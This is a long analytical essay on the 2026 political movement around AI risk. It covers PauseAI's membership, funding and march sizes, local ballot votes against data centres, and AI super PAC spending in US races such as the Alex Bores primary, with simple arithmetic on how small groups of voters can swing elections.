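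PauseAI UK's estimates give a better idea of how many people do the work. The group's director, Miller (2026), recalls in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that he was running it largely by himself a year earlier. In June 2026 he estimated that about 20 volunteers were helping behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. He hoped for 10,000 people giving five hours a month, but with the funding and staff he had, he thought there was about a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transformed the world.

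PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. If each were in a different congressional district, they would cover about one district in nine. The nuclear freeze campaign had a presence in three-quarters of districts by mid-1982. PauseAI US has only three employees, but it trains volunteers to lobby. In April 2026 it brought some of them to Washington to meet congressional staff. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, found those meetings hard to evaluate, though the staff asked useful questions and some seemed engaged.

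Paying a subscription is a clearer commitment than applying to volunteer. PauseAI France, which the federation describes as its first self-sustaining group, had just over 100 paying members in June 2026. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). That is about 150,000 times as many, or roughly 30,000 times per capita.

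The comparison is a little unfair, because the unions have had more than a century to recruit, and they offer their members better pay and protection at work, the sort of private benefit that Olson thought large groups needed. But it shows how much one alliance could matter. If one in a thousand of the workers the AFL-CIO represents took up catastrophic AI risk, that would be 15,000 people. They would have to be persuaded, though, because the AI programme the AFL-CIO launched in October 2025 is about workers' rights.

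A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction, PauseAI's main concern, than in other risks or grievances about AI. Membership figures therefore overstate the number of people organised around extinction, perhaps by a factor of two. The Australian group still tries to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction.

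### Who pays

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year, including the staff and other costs of its British group. Fournes contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's $17 million in 2024. PauseAI has achieved a lot for the money, including two international training conferences, but small donations were not its main source of income. Its funding plan includes a fundraiser so that it is "never again one grant away from closing".

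Totals for PauseAI's money are easy to confuse because they cover different periods and organisations. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its Dutch foundation dates from February 2024, and its first accounts run from then to the end of 2025. The $600,000 figure covers a period that starts a year earlier and continues into 2026, so it shouldn't match those accounts even if both are correct. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, as much as the federation spends in an average year. Adding that grant to the federation's total would combine the money of two separate organisations.

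The Future of Life Institute does not depend on a mass of small donors either. Its *Finances* page mentions more than 1,800 donations since soon after its founding in 2014, and one very large gift in 2021 from the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers, so far more people subscribe than donate.

Small subscriptions could support a group of PauseAI UK's size. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, which around 1,700 people could cover by paying £5 a month. If 20,000 people signed up during the alarm of September 2026, one in twelve of them paying that amount would be enough. The whole federation needs more, and da Rui and Fournes put the minimum for keeping its central team at $300,000 a year.

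In June, PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. It was still marching in late November, though possibly without its paid central team. National groups had begun raising their own money by then, and volunteers can organise a march without a head office.

### From two people to about a thousand

PauseAI UK's protests grew slowly after the first one in 2023. Miller recalls that by mid-2025 the largest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, by his count, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Pull the Plug, a newer group that organised the march with PauseAI, estimated 500. Miller's figures are for the largest number present at one time, and he warns that moving crowds are hard to count. The BBC and other large outlets covered the march.

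On 21 November 2026, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported "hundreds" of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives about 1,000 and says that PauseAI called it its largest rally to date. Both figures could be right if somewhat fewer than 1,000 people marched.

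This march came ten weeks after the September alarm, so it gives a rough idea of how many of PauseAI UK's new sign-ups became active. Foot reported "tens of thousands" of sign-ups, which means at least 20,000. If 1,000 people marched and all of them had signed up in September, one in twenty sign-ups attended. The real rate must be lower, since some marchers were already supporters. With 50,000 sign-ups and 500 marchers, it would be at most one in a hundred. Many of those who signed up probably live far from London, and some may have emailed their MP instead, but most have apparently not become active.

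Miller had noticed before the alarm that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. Whether November's turnout beat that trend depends on which of the February marchers are counted. Starting from all 300, the trend gives a little over 700 for November, so the turnout was about what one might have expected without the biggest burst of publicity the cause has ever had. Starting from only the 150 or so who came with PauseAI, the trend gives about 360, and a crowd of 1,000 would be nearly three times that.

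The trend is based on a handful of protests. One, in February 2025, was unusually small because Miller was busy and put less work into it, which suggests that turnout depends as much on organisers' time as on public alarm. Miller imagines a march of a million people. Growing from 1,000 marchers to that size would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the old pace, unless a disaster brought people out sooner.

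Other causes can draw much larger crowds in London. More than 250,000 people marched there for the Palestinians on 10 October 2026, according to a report in a Palestinian outlet (Keenan, 2026, *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians*). Organisers and sympathetic reporters often overestimate crowds, but even a tenth of that number would have been 25 times PauseAI's best turnout.

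Pull the Plug, which is mainly concerned with near-term harms, held its own march with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on Saturday 5 December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage, data centres and the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and invites people to march in climate, anti-racist or trade union blocs. Mills reports that hundreds came. The march was not clearly larger than PauseAI's, although the results of the British message experiment might have suggested it would be. This may be because PauseAI had just gained so many supporters, or because the average person's willingness to act has little to do with who attends a march.

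Da Rui and Fournes write that at a citizens' assembly after the February march, people who had come because of present-day harms converged on the demand for a pause. Someone who attended disputes this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight, listed their worries and changed nobody's mind, and that the organising groups had agreed on the demand before the march. The same person complained that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. If this account is right, the march was an alliance of people with different worries, and it is not evidence that one worry leads to another.

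### A walkout with many partners

The most ambitious American effort in 2026 was Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August. It demands "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the profits, and "a slowdown" that would prevent the development of systems that pose existential risks. It plans to turn anger about jobs, children and electricity bills into support for a federal law that also covers catastrophic risk.

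Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for bringing in millions of people in 2026, agreeing on a programme with other organisations in 2027, pressing candidates in the 2028 elections, and having binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. The group's first big test was a national walkout on 20 October 2026. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, including an organiser from another group, Stop the AI Race. One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

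If every site had drawn a crowd of that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide, though some sites may well have drawn more. The event was on a Tuesday, and many of the planned walkouts were at universities, where students can leave a class more easily than most people can leave work. An early list of 22 sites in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included 19 campuses.

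The low turnout in San Francisco is more surprising given who supported the walkout. Irreplaceable named 22 partners, including the large union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which organises young people on climate change. But an organisation can lend its name with little effort, while getting its members to attend takes much more staff time and goodwill. The churches and unions that endorsed the nuclear freeze often mobilised their members too. Irreplaceable was only two months old at the time, so its partners may yet do more.

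### Training people to train others

PauseAI expects to grow through what it calls recursive organising, in which each organiser trains others who go on to train more. Da Rui and Fournes describe how this works in Germany. When someone in a new city shows interest in leading a group, an experienced volunteer helps them plan the first event, travels there and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others. The national organisation tries to make sure the group could survive losing its leader, because early groups sometimes collapsed when one or two people moved away.

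Research on earlier movements gives the model some support. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause. The main difference was that those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to have friends who were going and experience of organising. If AI risk is similar, a worried person is more likely to become active because a friend asks than because of another frightening headline.

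Fast growth could also bring in people who want to change PauseAI's purpose. PauseAI therefore lets local groups run their own activities but requires them to accept a common mission and message. Its central team can stop a rebellious group from using the PauseAI name, though it can't stop the group's members from leaving. In June PauseAI was still working to gain control of the websites and social media accounts that its local groups use.

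In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a simpler way to prevent drift. People would join her planned group, Firebell, by endorsing a statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. They would then spread the warning and recruit others. Every member would at least have accepted the central claim, which PauseAI cannot assume of its own recruits. But endorsing a statement takes about as little effort as signing a petition, so Firebell would still need to find out which members would do more.

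PauseAI has shown that it can train a first group of organisers, and some of those have trained others. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended its Brussels conference in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian group. It is not yet clear whether this will continue once growth depends on people the founders have never met. Suppose 100 organisers each train one new organiser a year who stays, and 30% of the existing ones drop out each year. There would be 170 organisers after one year and more than 1,400 after five. If each trained only one who stayed every four years, the same dropout rate would leave about 77 after five years.

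Fournes was more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years. But paying for people's training and travel doesn't guarantee that they will stay. PauseAI had no figures on how many people took part in a campaign until 2026, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that it was too early to tell what effect its new structure was having.

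## Whether opposition to data centres is a constituency for AI risk

Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, have drawn far more people into politics than catastrophic risk has. In April 2026, people in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax incentives of the kind that attract data centres, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. PauseAI's largest march, in London, drew about 1,000 people at most. Voting takes less effort than marching, but politicians have more reason to care about votes. If even some of these voters would back laws against catastrophic AI risk, the cause would gain the mass base it lacks.

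### Forty contests out of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Seventeen of the 27 were full or partial bans. Nine of the 40 results were advisory.

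In Janesville, Wisconsin, 62.82% of voters approved a binding rule requiring a public vote on any plan worth more than $450 million for a former General Motors site (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% opposed building data centres for AI (Isabel Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

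Harwood's vote was just as lopsided in the other direction. Of its roughly 940 residents, 430 voted, and 325 of them rejected the measure (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The result is weak evidence that Harwood likes data centres. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for future large projects, and would not have affected the data centre already under construction. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was simply about data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure's supporters largely blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*). But business groups also campaigned against the Janesville measure, and lost.

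The 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country. Ohio held 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By September, 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled had come from citizen petitions (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*), so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organised.

National polls suggest that people elsewhere would have voted much the same way. In May, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly, according to Gallup (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In late September, Quinnipiac found 72% opposed and 21% in favour, according to EconoTimes. Other polls found less opposition, partly because they made it easier not to take a side, but opposition grew quickly in those too. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), the share who opposed a data centre within three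 miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

Olson's theory predicts that people will organise around this kind of cause. The noise and much of the other nuisance from a data centre fall on a few thousand neighbours, so each has a lot at stake, and in a town the size of Harwood a few hundred votes decide the outcome. Organising over a larger area has been harder. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Yet supporters of a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution that would have banned new data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

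A ballot measure also lets voters oppose a data centre without voting against their party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This helps explain how 40 of 41 contests could go one way when only 1% of voters in Cygnal's poll said AI had driven their vote.

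It is too early to say whether the opposition will last, but it did not end with the midterms. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) lists further votes for December, including one on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and one on a ban on large data centres in Mandan, North Dakota.

### What people objected to

Electricity bills and water use are the main objections to data centres in polls. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed a local data centre. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centres, cites a Pew survey in which 38% of Americans said data centres raise home energy costs and 30% said they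 worsen life for people nearby. Only 6% thought they improved either.

The measures mostly concern land, power, water and tax breaks. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. Perry, also in Ohio, wants financial guarantees from developers who seek certain tax breaks. Neither rule depends on what the computers are for, so a data centre used to stream films could face the same obstacles as one used to train a dangerous AI system.

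In Harwood the complaints were about noise and secrecy. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the review measure, worried about noise because an elementary school is about a mile from the site. He told Rogelberg that residents had learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer two months earlier. "People deserve a say in projects of this scope," said his wife, Amanda. The developer replied that it had held town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law required.

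Campaigners in Janesville gave a similar account. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer, told Schulz that many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns, and that the measure would make its government more accountable.

Some objections were less specific. Focus groups run by Cygnal's founder described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", Mills reports, and some participants wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Telling people that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, who said those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that wider anxieties about AI had influenced people's view of the buildings, but warned against treating their complaints about bills and water as irrational.

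Few of these objections are about catastrophe. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), a July survey of 1,000 registered voters, found that voters deeply distrusted data centres but worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

### Three different things to oppose

A person can oppose a data centre, oppose AI, or want to prevent an AI catastrophe without holding the other two positions. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its local effects would have no objection if it were built 500 miles away. Someone who opposes AI more generally may dislike what it does to jobs or art, wherever the computers are. Someone concerned about catastrophic risk wants to change how companies develop and test the most powerful systems, and might not mind a data centre next door if those systems were safe.

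Many people hold one of these views without the others. In a CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home. So at least a quarter wanted AI development to continue but did not support a data centre nearby. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that most Americans used AI at least once a day, and that most wanted data centre construction to slow down or stop.

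Trends over time are less clear. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey that ended in March, 49% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. The center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that this share had risen by 12 points, while people's expectations of AI and views on regulating it had hardly changed. So growing fear of AI probably did not cause the rise. But Boudreau found that AI had become much less popular since December, over roughly the period when local opposition jumped, though much of that fall may have come before March. People who already distrusted AI may also have learned only later that someone might build a data centre near them.

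### The case that they are allies

Companies make AI more capable partly by using more computing power, so building fewer data centres, or building them later, could slow progress. Some of the votes affect real projects, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters refused to rezone four areas of land that a developer wanted for a $6 billion data centre. Even if those voters were worried about their wells, anyone who thinks researchers need more time to make AI safe has a reason to welcome the delay.

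The other reason is a shared opponent. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms" of one problem, a small set of investors and executives who gather enormous power and answer to nobody. He thinks people who protest about these issues may well believe in the larger danger too. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, calls such issues "side roads" to the same destination.

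The complaint about secrecy supports this argument better than the complaint about bills. Residents of Harwood thought a company and a few officials had failed to consult them on a decision that would change their lives. People who fear superintelligence say the same about AI companies, on a much larger scale. A voter who wants a public hearing before a company builds a data centre may not find it strange to demand an independent test before a company releases a dangerous model.

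### The case that they are not

A developer refused in one town can try another. After the Janesville vote, a Milwaukee business association warned that referendums create uncertainty "that can cause investment to move elsewhere". Such moves would also limit how much local votes could slow AI, since the computers would work equally well in another state or country. The new rules also leave existing data centres running, and Ohio alone has more than 200. To slow AI, refusals would need to be common enough to use up the good sites, or at least to make the remaining ones much slower or more expensive to develop. A company short of computing power might also restrict its customers' access before its researchers'.

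Opponents might also relent if developers offered better terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more transparency about data centres, asked 2,202 registered voters to choose between three views. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 42% said data centres brought benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. ARI combines the first two groups to report that 71% want stronger rules or limits. But a developer could disclose its energy use and protect residents, as the 42% want, without making AI any safer.

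Other polls support the same conclusion. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by promising to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. In New Jersey, Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* found that 56% of respondents would support banning data centres from their town, but 84% wanted large ones to supply their own electricity.

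Still, such promises can be expensive. The developers of the Joliet data centre are in court because they refuse to pay $587 million in advance to protect other customers from the project's electricity costs. If companies will not pay to address opponents' concerns, the opposition could last for years. But its aims might still be unrelated to catastrophe, and Leicht worries that a movement built on demands like data centre moratoriums would eventually abandon the issue of extinction altogether.

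### What would settle it

Settling this question would require knowing whether people who oppose data centres also support AI safety laws, and whether they keep supporting them once their local grievance is gone. Quinnipiac asked the same people about both subjects in its September poll, which gives limited evidence on the first point. Since 72% opposed a local data centre and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development, at least 58% must have held both views, or at least four in five of the opponents. But nearly everyone else may have wanted the standards too, so the poll doesn't show that opponents of data centres are especially promising recruits.

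The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In its June survey, 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, 38% would keep it out and a majority would allow it. At face value, rules on AI matter enough to change the minds of about a third of the opponents. This is encouraging for people who want safety laws, since they could offer to accept construction in exchange. People who want a pause have much less reason for encouragement, because those voters would let the data centre go ahead.

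However, a promise of almost any kind might reassure people. *Polling Memo* (2026), from the clean-energy campaign group Climate Power, found that voters supported data centres powered by clean energy by a margin of 25 points. A better experiment would randomly offer some voters a guarantee on their bills, others a guarantee on AI safety, and others both. If the guarantee on bills won over as many opponents as the guarantee on safety, and offering both won over hardly any more, then few opponents were objecting to dangerous AI.

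A safety group could also find out what these people will do by asking some supporters of a local campaign, chosen at random, to write to their senators about mandatory testing of AI models, and asking the rest to write about electricity bills. Janesville would be a good place to try this because the data centre proposal there has already collapsed, so people who still wrote about AI testing would have no building to stop. If supporters wrote about AI testing only in towns where a developer was still trying to build, safety campaigners could expect to lose them when the developer left.

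## Candidates, endorsements and campaign money

Votes on data centres decide what a developer may build in one town, but laws on catastrophic AI risk depend on legislators. Campaigners can offer a candidate money, endorsements or votes. Money pays for advertisements, often about other subjects, which can win over people who have never thought about AI. An endorsement tells people who trust the endorser whom to support. Campaigners can offer money and endorsements without a mass constituency, but they need one to offer the votes of people who would switch candidates over AI. Those votes are hard to detect because ballots don't record reasons. In 2026 supporters of AI regulation proved that they could raise money, but they learned much less about whether AI changes how people vote, even from a primary on which AI groups spent more than $27 million.

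### The Democratic primary in Manhattan

On 23 June 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, chose a candidate to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One of the eight candidates, state assembly member Alex Bores, made AI regulation the main theme of his campaign.

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and spent four years at Palantir, a data analysis company, which he says he left over its work for the immigration authorities. In the assembly he sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers that the governor signed in December 2025. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, he wanted Congress to tax companies' use of AI, protect children and make large developers disclose how they test for safety. He also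 proposed payments to people who lose their jobs to AI. Much of this concerned near-term harms, and Bores gave NOTUS the example of a child obsessed with a chatbot to explain why voters would care. So even a landslide win for Bores would not have shown that many people base their vote on the risk of human extinction.

Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC network, pledged $10 million to keep him out of Congress. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, then spent an initial $450,000 to support him.

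Alex Bores's supporters far outspent Leading the Future. Federal filings in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) show that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent $8.16 million against him. PACs that support AI safety rules spent $19 million in his favour, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), or $19.26 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which cites federal data. Reports of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, so other PACs supporting Bores probably spent the remaining $6 million or so of the $19 million.

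Bores put AI regulation at the centre of his advertisements, but Leading the Future did not attack him for supporting it. According to his campaign, the network attacked him for having worked at Palantir and told voters that he was secretly on the AI industry's side. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. The attack makes sense if the network's strategists thought Manhattan Democrats liked AI regulation.

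Fortune (2026) reports that AI and crypto groups also seldom mentioned technology in the Illinois primaries in March, and ran advertisements about Donald Trump instead. A win after such a campaign is evidence of how voters view Trump or respond to advertising, but hardly any evidence of how they view AI.

Bores's two main rivals had stronger endorsements. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had the support of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Both rivals attacked Bores over the money spent to support him. At a debate in June, Schlossberg said that Bores was "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher pointed out that no big AI company was backing his own campaign. Sledge reports that Anthropic had given millions to a nonprofit tied to Public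 First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, but that distinction is hard to explain in a debate.

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came a distant third.

### What the result can show

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted this among the network's first victories in a competitive election. The network did not celebrate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. The industry spent $8 million and, on AI laws, may have gained only a less famous opponent.

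It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. That and Think Big's spending brought the outside money against Bores to about $18.2 million, slightly less than the $19.3 million spent for him. Rogelberg notes that Lasher had been the favourite anyway.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, believes the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. This is plausible, since few state legislators get national attention. But many candidates in a crowded race start in single digits because voters have not heard of them, and Bores then got $19 million of advertising and other help. Nobody can tell from the result how much of his rise came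 from anger at the industry and how much from his allies' money.

Bores told Pluribus News, in an interview published by Arizona Capitol Times (2026), that the result showed a supposedly minor issue was "actually at the forefront". Brad Carson, who chairs Public First, had said before the vote that even a very narrow defeat would prove there was political support for regulation. He also warned against reading too much into the race. That warning was sounder than his claim about a narrow defeat, because a candidate with $19 million behind him can lose narrowly for reasons unrelated to his main issue.

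The contest was also a poor test because voters who wanted AI regulated could choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law, or Schlossberg, who called it "watered down". Support for regulation in the district was therefore probably much higher than 35%, but the share of voters who chose Bores for that reason could be far lower. A race between Bores and an opponent of AI regulation would have been a better test, but Leading the Future endorsed none of his rivals, perhaps because none of the main ones agreed with the group.

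### The season's record

Both networks won nearly all their other primaries. According to an article the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu posted around July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First had entered 11 races and lost only Bores's. It planned to enter 50 to 60 by November.

These records look better than they are, because the groups mostly backed people who were likely to win. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI PACs usually support incumbents, and incumbents rarely lose. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* names several sitting members of Congress whom Leading the Future endorsed. Of the 26 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 won. If each had a 95% chance of winning, 24.7 would be expected to win even if the group's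 money had no effect.

The crypto industry, whose super PAC Fairshake was the model for Leading the Future, had already used this method. The technology writer Molly White calls it a "back the winners" strategy in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

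Before the election, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) classified 171 contests in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. The outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them, but these received only 18% of the money. The major spending networks backed no underdogs. White also counted $79 million from AI super PACs alone across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. About a third of the $79 million was spent on the Bores race.

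*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina's Senate contest, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

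The table combines the primary results with the close November races that *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) had recorded by the morning after the vote. In North Carolina, Alabama and Nebraska, the networks had spent their money on the candidate's primary.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
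| Primaries, by about July | 25 candidates won, 1 lost, 2 had yet to face voters | 10 candidates won, 1 lost |
| New York's 12th district | Spent $8.16 million against Bores, who lost | Spent $12–15 million for Bores, who lost |
| Close races in November | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and North Carolina's 1st district | Won Colorado's 8th district and the Nebraska Senate race, lost Alabama's 2nd district |

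Democrats won four of the five November races in the table. Public First did better than its rival partly because it opposed a Republican incumbent in Colorado, Gabe Evans, spending $600,000 against him. The Republican it backed in Alabama lost. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so these results are weak evidence that voters preferred one side's position on AI.

Scott Wiener's House campaign in San Francisco was also an imperfect test. As a state senator, he wrote the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, so his record on AI was similar to Bores's. But Wiener had held elected office in the city for more than a decade and was at least as well known for his housing laws. Local voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to support or oppose him.

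The networks' caution may be more informative than their wins. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election, so it was not short of money. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The network may also have been saving money for later, or buying goodwill from candidates who were sure to win seats in Congress. But Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which fits the specialists' explanation better.

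### What a small group of voters can decide

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a race and 1% of them decide based on AI, the share that Cygnal found after the midterms. If those 1,000 people split 800 to 200 for the candidate who favours AI safety, that candidate gains a net 600 votes, or 0.6% of the total.

That is usually the most the issue could have added. If the 1,000 would have split evenly without it, AI changed the margin by the full 0.6 points. If they would have split 70 to 30 anyway, because people who worry about AI already leaned towards that candidate, then AI added only 0.2 points. The effect can exceed 0.6 only if the issue wins over people who would mostly have voted for the opponent. In general:

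change in margin = 2 × share of voters who decide on AI × (share of them who back the candidate − share who would have done so anyway)

With the figures above, 2 × 1% × (80% − 50%) gives 0.6 points. Only a handful of the 435 House races in 2024 were that close. But the Republicans would have lost their majority that year if three of their seats had gone to the Democrats, so a handful of races can decide which party controls the House.

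In New York, Bores finished 4.1 points behind Lasher. He would have tied if 2.05% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, or if 4.1% had switched from Schlossberg or another candidate, since those switches would not have reduced Lasher's total. He could also have tied by turning out that second number of people from among those who stayed home. Calvin puts the gap at a few thousand people, and there is no evidence in the membership figures of AI safety groups that any of them has that many active supporters in one district.

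By the same calculation, he would have closed the gap if another 6.8% of the electorate had been issue voters, assuming they split 80 to 20 between him and Lasher and would otherwise have divided evenly. But Lasher also supported AI regulation, so a 60 to 40 split may be more realistic, which raises the figure to 20.5%. That would be a remarkably large share for an issue that ranked 29th of 39 in importance in a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, although it had gained more ground than any other issue.

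### Why primaries and threats change the sum

A group of voters can influence a primary even if it is too small to affect the general election. Imagine a district where 300,000 people vote in the general election and 60,000 in the dominant party's primary. If 3,000 people would choose a candidate based on AI and all of them vote in both elections, they make up 1% of general election voters and 5% of primary voters. An 80 to 20 split among them would add 3 points to their preferred candidate's margin in the primary, compared with 0.6 points in the general election. Party loyalty also matters less in a primary because all the candidates belong to the same party, so someone who wants AI regulated can vote for it without abandoning the Republicans or the Democrats.

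Money also has more influence in primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, helped three candidates win nominations in crowded Texas primaries. It spent about $747,000 supporting one of them, Gober, nearly half of all the advertising spending on his behalf. That could easily decide a race in which voters barely know the candidates. Primaries therefore help whichever side organises for them, and so far the industry has probably gained more from them with its money than safety campaigners have with their votes.

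The threat of campaign spending can deter legislators even if no one carries it out. Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring a strong AI bill carries a 10% chance of provoking a multimillion-dollar attack, and that such an attack would cut the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the expected chance of re-election by 2 percentage points, which may be enough to deter a sponsor who expects no reward. Leading the Future would not have to spend any money against that legislator, and the abandoned bill would not appear in any count of wins and losses.

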